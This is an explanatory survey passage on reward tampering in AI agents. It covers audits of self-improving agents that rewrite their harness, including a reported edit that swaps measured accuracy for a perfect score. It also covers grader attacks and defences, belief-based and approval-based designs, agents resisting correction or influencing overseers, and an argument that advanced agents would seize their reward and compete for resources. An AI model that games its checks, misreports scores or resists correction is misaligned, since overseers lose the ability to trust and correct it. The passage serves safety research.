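Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its code and often records its scores. They repeatedly propose changes, test them and keep the versions that do best. Access restrictions are hard to maintain for these agents because their job is to edit code that may include part of their own reward process.

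*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to inspect the published runs of four systems that edit their own harness and of ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace instead. Luna flagged tampering in all five. The share of iterations with at least one finding ranged from 18% in AFlow to 85% in ADAS. In one typical example, two lines hidden among useful edits replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the program saves it.

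Tampering that appeared early often persisted. In the two systems with the longest runs, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, the final best agents had an average of 3.5 and 5.2 findings of tampering, respectively, some dating from the first ten of 80 to 100 iterations. Selection works like reinforcement here, because an edit that raises the score helps that version of the agent survive even if the edit doesn't make the agent better.

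The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The definition of tampering is broad enough to include mislabeling where a result came from. In tests with planted edits, Luna also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag about half of all clean iterations if each contained ten harmless edits and its errors were independent. The harmless planted edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, but even with a low error rate, a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of edits grows.

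### The reply from defenders

Defenders can use capable AI as well. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna repaired graders against three stronger attacking models and lowered the success rate of all three. A defender usually has advantages that an attacker lacks, such as full access to the grader's code. When the search for flaws was done without that access, the repaired graders stopped far fewer attacks, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of attempts instead of 63.1%. More capable models are also better at spotting tampering. Three versions of GPT-5.6, in rising order of capability, found 75%, 79% and 87% of the edits that Wang, Zhang and Shao planted, though the most capable version also raised more false alarms than the other two.

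Defenders can also block many exploits with one change. When Zeng and colleagues applied the same repairs without first moving the graders to a separate environment, attackers using published exploits still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 5.2% with separation. A redesign can close routes nobody has thought of yet by removing something they all depend on. For example, an agent can't overwrite a score file it can't reach, however many methods it knows.

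This reply is strongest for narrow interfaces. Suppose the agent's environment can send the grader only a list of 100 whole numbers, each below a fixed limit. The program that receives them can be short enough for engineers to prove that it handles every possible list correctly. The proof holds no matter who chooses the numbers, so a more capable agent gains no advantage at that interface. In the earlier calculation, this would be one of the 99% of barriers with no gap.

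Even a narrow interface can have flaws when it hasn't been proved correct. In one of SplitBench's conversions, the trusted program used a number reported by the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. A proof also covers only the modeled parts of a system. It may assume, for example, that the operating system enforces its own rules, but Houlamy and colleagues note that current models can already exploit a misconfigured container.

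Many tasks can't be graded through a narrow interface. A grader can compare a list of numbers with the right answers, but a working website, a research report or a conversation with a customer gives the agent many more ways to influence the grader. If the grader is a person, nobody can prove that they will judge every possible input correctly. The argument that access restrictions will hold is therefore strongest for programming and mathematics, where much of the current training happens, and weakest where reward depends on human judgment.

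### What measurement would decide

Both sides predict how the success of attacks changes with the attacker's ability. Researchers could test these predictions by keeping several barriers of different designs unchanged and attacking each with successive generations of models, giving every generation the same budget and full knowledge of the design. They would count only attempts that altered the reward process or its inputs, not those that exploited weak tests. If success rose with every generation even against the narrowest interface, Everitt and Hutter's forecast would look right. If it rose against shared environments but stayed near zero against narrow interfaces, some access restrictions could last.

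In a parallel test, defenders could repair the barriers using models from the same generation as the attackers. If the frozen barriers failed but the repaired ones held, safety would depend on defenders keeping up with attackers. Zeng and colleagues tested a weaker defender against stronger attackers at a single point in time. No published study appears to have followed the same barriers across several generations of models.

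Very low success rates would be hard to measure this way. If n independent attempts all fail, that rules out only success rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 307 completed attacks on SplitBench revealed no flaw in the framework itself, which rules out a rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take around three million attempts, all of them failures. The test would also have to include agents that train against the barrier, because an attacker that starts afresh each time cannot build on a success.

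## Do designs without the incentive stay safe as agents become more capable?

Even millions of failed attacks on a barrier would not show that it can stop the next generation of agents. Everitt and Hutter make a stronger claim for designs that remove the incentive, calling them "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability", though only with respect to reward tampering.

A more capable agent predicts better, plans further ahead and finds actions that a weaker one would miss. In a causal influence diagram, this changes the probability of each outcome and the policy the agent follows, but it doesn't add arrows. The path test depends only on the arrows, so its guarantee holds however capable the agent is.

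The safety argument for these designs holds only if the causal diagram is right, and a more capable agent can make use of a causal link that the designer left out. Current-reward-function optimization, for example, assumes that the reward function is private. If engineers can in fact read the function, this makes little difference to a weak agent, which can't predict how they would react. A stronger agent may realize that a reassuring reward function would win it more freedom, which gives it a reason to tamper with the function. The assumption is false for both agents, but tests on the weak one would not reveal this.

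The claim is also limited to tampering. An agent with no incentive to tamper can still do damage by accident or pursue the wrong goal.

### False inputs and belief-based rewards

Scoring plans with the current reward function protects the function but not the information it receives. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a second version of their gridworld, in which the agent sees only four tiles at a time. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to what the agent sees, and the fake diamond stays in view as the agent moves around.

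The board has one real diamond, so an agent can honestly earn a reward of at most 1 per step. An agent that collects four fake diamonds fills its view with them and earns 4 per step by looking at the goal area. Current-reward-function optimization doesn't prevent this, because the current function also counts the four fakes as diamonds.

An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, since it needs the information for planning. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent no longer has this reason to keep that camera's view clear.

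A reward function with access to the agent's whole history could in principle solve the problem by rewarding only the right sequence of moves, but a designer who knew those moves could program them directly.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical solution, which Everitt and Hutter call belief-based rewards. An agent that plans ahead keeps an internal summary of the state of the world, called its belief state. The designer calculates reward from the belief state instead of the camera image, so R(Oₜ; Θ) becomes R(Bₜ; Θ), where Oₜ is the observation and Bₜ is the belief state. An agent that has taped four pictures to its lens doesn't believe it has four diamonds, so it gets no reward for them.

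The agent might now gain by changing how it forms beliefs. Suppose it is 90% confident that the diamond is in the goal area. One predictive model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would give the opposite result if the agent switched models. To address this, Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent score the future with its current predictive model. A TI-considering agent then has a reason to preserve that model. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

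Belief-based rewards also require the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent can earn reward by entering them. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, because otherwise nothing would cause its belief state to record this. Both conditions are easy to meet on a small board. A more capable agent represents much more of the world, perhaps in ways that nobody understands, so its beliefs will probably be harder to interpret.

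### Easy and hard wireheading

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides reward tampering, which many writers call "wireheading", into an easy problem and a hard one.

The easy problem is the one that current-reward-function optimization solves, where the designer already has a function that scores outcomes well.

In the hard problem, the right score depends on what a person wants, and the agent may be able to make the person easier to satisfy. Feedback tampering is part of this problem. Approval-directed agents replace the function with the person's judgment of each action. Demski sees difficulties in trusting a learned model of that judgment and in making such agents competitive with agents that plan ahead.

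Belief-based rewards can also run into the hard problem if the reward function has to learn from examples. Suppose people label examples of bridge building to train a classifier that detects it in an AI's model of the world. Playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera won't trigger the classifier, because the AI's model will contain a screen and no bridge. But the classifier may have learned to detect "situations that people labeled as bridge building", which fits the training data at least as well as the intended meaning. More examples can't rule this out, because people would have to label those too.

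Demski suggests asking people to classify events in imaginary worlds where nobody is labeling anything. They could do this only if the agent's model came with an explanation they understood, so the method again depends on someone interpreting what the agent believes.

### The approver as the remaining target

In designs based on approval, an agent can still target the person or model that gives the approval. MONA leaves an incentive to mislead the approver within a single step, and decoupled approval doesn't protect against misleading descriptions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) suggests that agents may have more reason to learn to trick people as they grow more powerful. Its example is an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward if the answer is correct, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

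Feedback can reinforce unwanted behavior even if the agent deceives nobody. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The model being trained writes the replies, and each comparison records which reply people preferred but not why. If the model's better replies share an unwanted trait, training can reinforce that trait along with the quality of the replies.

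To build a model with this flaw, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its replies were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best reply to each prompt with the worst.

When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.2% of the pairs it labeled, only the chosen reply mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected reply did. When people labeled the pairs, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. Training on the preferences with either of two standard methods raised the share of all replies that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

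Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies has a similar effect. In a version without the trigger phrase, 45.4% of replies mentioned AI. If those replies always scored higher than the others, the best of N would mention AI with probability 1 − 0.546ᴺ, which is 70% for two replies and 91% for four. The measured rates were 65.0% for two, 81.6% for four and 97.2% for sixteen. When replies with and without the word were about equally good, the rate did not rise.

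A better reward model doesn't solve the problem. Four outside reward models that penalized the word still chose more replies containing it, because those replies were better. Two methods for making reward models more robust limited the word to at most 59% and 67% of replies, but also lost much of the improvement in quality. The same selection process amplified all nine other traits tested, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and self-preservation.

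Hahm and colleagues distinguish this from reward tampering because the model influences the reward function to reinforce the trait rather than to gain reward. A design can therefore remove every incentive to tamper and still let the trait spread. Decoupled approval probably wouldn't stop it, since a reply has the same quality and trait whether or not the agent sends it. MONA wouldn't either if each reply is one step.

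The researchers created the link between quality and trait themselves, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces one. A capable model might create such a link deliberately by doing worse work whenever it left the trait out, but the researchers didn't test this.

An agent with a good objective may still interfere with what people see, so an overseer who catches an agent hiding something can't be sure that its goal is wrong. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied an AI assistant working with a human when each sees only part of the situation. They proved that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with the human's observations, even if the human acts optimally.

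### Indifference is not protection

An agent that gains nothing by changing its reward process also loses nothing by damaging it, so it won't make a detour to avoid the damage. In REALab, even the agent trained on the true reward disturbed the feedback blocks in 6% of episodes.

A more capable agent should have fewer clumsy accidents, but it will also find shortcuts that a weaker agent would miss, and it can do more harm when it takes one. Everitt and Hutter leave such side effects to future work.

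Penalizing the damage can bring back the incentive to resist correction, as the bonus for unchanged parameters did in the gridworld. The researcher Michael Cohen raises a similar objection, in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, to Krakovna and colleagues' proposal to reward agents for keeping their starting state within reach. Control over the world makes it easier to keep any state within reach, so a capable agent might seek more control.

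An agent's indifference also may not extend to the programs it creates. Cohen considers an agent that plans as if nobody could press its off switch. It has no reason to guard the switch, but it might launch other programs to help with its goal, and these would keep running after someone turned the agent off. A TI-ignoring agent has a similar weakness. If it launches programs before the user corrects its reward function, they may keep pursuing the old one. The corrected agent would then have an incentive to stop them but might not be able to.

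An agent that is indifferent to its reward function doesn't look for gaps in the access restrictions around it, so those restrictions only have to prevent accidents. Ordinary file permissions may be enough for that, even with a very capable agent.

### A wrong goal, pursued well

Removing the incentive to tamper doesn't make the reward function correct. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the initial function rewards rocks, but each rock in the goal area lowers the designer's intended reward by 1 per step. Suppose the user corrects the function at step 50. An agent that needs 40 steps to bring in both rocks will have lowered the total intended reward by about 20 by then, while a more capable agent that needs only 10 steps will have lowered it by about 80.

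An agent with a correct goal may still have an incentive to interfere with the people in charge of it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected. The chance that people will override the agent lowers its expected success. If its goal is human welfare, it has a reason not to harm people, but it can still gain by influencing the few who can override it.

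The conclusion can reverse for an agent that is unsure of its goal, because an override may give it information about what people want. This favors direct learning agents over TI-considering ones. However, a capable agent may resolve its uncertainty quickly and then have less reason to defer. TI-ignoring agents avoid the problem because they don't take future corrections into account when planning.

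### Would advanced agents intervene in their own reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward would probably come to interfere with that reward. In the paper's main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is, and a camera passes the number to an agent as its reward.

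The number on the box has always matched the number the camera records, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward comes from the camera. From then on, the agent tries to make the camera record a 1.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that this would be fatal for humanity. The agent would compete with us for all the energy on Earth, because more energy could always make the camera slightly safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people.

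Cohen's essay sets out the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible and costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
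6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win.

The redesigned agents break different assumptions of the argument, and some may break none. Cohen thinks reward function tampering is not a real problem for agents that plan with a known reward function, because they don't need to model that function as something they could change. But they could still tamper with their inputs. All six assumptions hold for an agent that scores camera images with its current reward function, and Cohen expects it to build other agents to secure images that score highly.

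Cohen rejects belief-based rewards as a remedy because they would require designers to supply a perfect model of the world. Everitt and Hutter's version doesn't require this, because the agent can learn its model. But someone still has to work out what the learned model's internal states mean. If they succeed, Cohen's argument no longer applies, because it assumes the agent has to infer its goal from what it observes.

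A direct learning agent stays safe only if the third assumption is false for it. Its designers specify how people's behavior relates to what those people want, and that specification has to rule out the possibility that the goal is simply to produce certain data.

The fourth assumption doesn't hold for a counterfactual agent, because it learns about its goal only from the rewards it would have received under the safe policy. If that policy never puts paper in front of the camera, the agent can't learn anything about its goal from the experiment. It remains unsure which hypothesis is right and tries to satisfy both. In the example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera, use vast resources to protect it, and also try to make the world good. Cohen thinks this design may be promising, although it would be hard to compute.

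MONA also gives reason to doubt the fourth assumption. An agent that looks only one step ahead can't use the result of an experiment later, so even an experiment with a small downside isn't worth running. The same applies to decoupled approval when the agent maximizes only its next rating. Cohen questions the usefulness of training an agent on people's estimates of each action's value. Such an agent would do roughly what a person would do after considering every option, so it would be no more capable than an imitator.

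Access restrictions target the fifth assumption. Cohen and colleagues have separately proposed sealing a short-sighted agent and its operator in a box for each episode, so that a theoretical argument could rule out interference.

### Replies to the argument

Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target. This challenges the first assumption, because an agent that doesn't pursue reward may never try to work out where it comes from. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that must learn one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then do that.

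Critics replied that people learn new games by starting from a general idea of success and adjusting it. Cohen answers that if an agent uses reward to adjust its idea of success and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimizing reward and would try the same strategy elsewhere. The claim that it is optimizing reward is convincing for tasks in which reward is the only clue to success. It is less certain that the agent would try the same strategy elsewhere. In Wu and Tang's experiment, models that had learned to program without access to the tests rarely rewrote the tests when they later got access. However, those models were small and already knew how to do the task.

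One could also tell the agent to make the world better. On the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), Cohen said there was no clear way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. This objection is weaker now that language models follow written instructions well. But developers reinforce that behavior with ratings and tests, so a model could still learn to score well on these instead of following the instruction.

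An agent that stops receiving reward after training, such as a language model whose parameters stay fixed after deployment, can't run the experiment. This is another reason to deny the fourth assumption. But Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning, and the argument would apply to those.

### The designs compared

Everitt and Hutter note that nearly all their designs use one of two techniques. Some score the future with the current version of a variable, which later actions can't change. Others make reward depend on something the agent can learn about but not influence. Approval-based designs instead limit which consequences count toward an action's training signal. The table also includes access restrictions for comparison.

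| Design | Arrow it removes | Assumption it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | From action to reward function | The barrier has no gaps | A capable agent finds a gap |
| Current-reward-function optimization, TI-considering | From later reward functions to the reward the agent maximizes | The reward function is private, state-based and uninformative | The agent resists correction |
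| Current-reward-function optimization, TI-ignoring | The same, and from later reward functions to the actions the agent plans | The reward function is private and state-based | The agent damages the function by accident, or pursues a wrong one until someone corrects it |
| Direct learning | From the user's feedback to reward | The designer correctly specifies how feedback reflects what the user wants | The agent dismisses a genuine correction |
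| Counterfactual reward function | From the actual reward function to reward | The agent can predict what the function would have been under the safe policy | The agent ignores corrections that the safe policy would not have prompted |
| Belief-based rewards | From observation directly to reward | The reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly | The agent enters belief states that the function misreads |
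| Decoupled approval | From the action taken to the rating that reinforces it | Approval is accurate, and corruption affects all queries equally | An action raises only its own ratings |
| MONA | From later states and rewards to the current action's objective | The overseer can judge a step without seeing its outcome | The agent misleads the overseer within one step |
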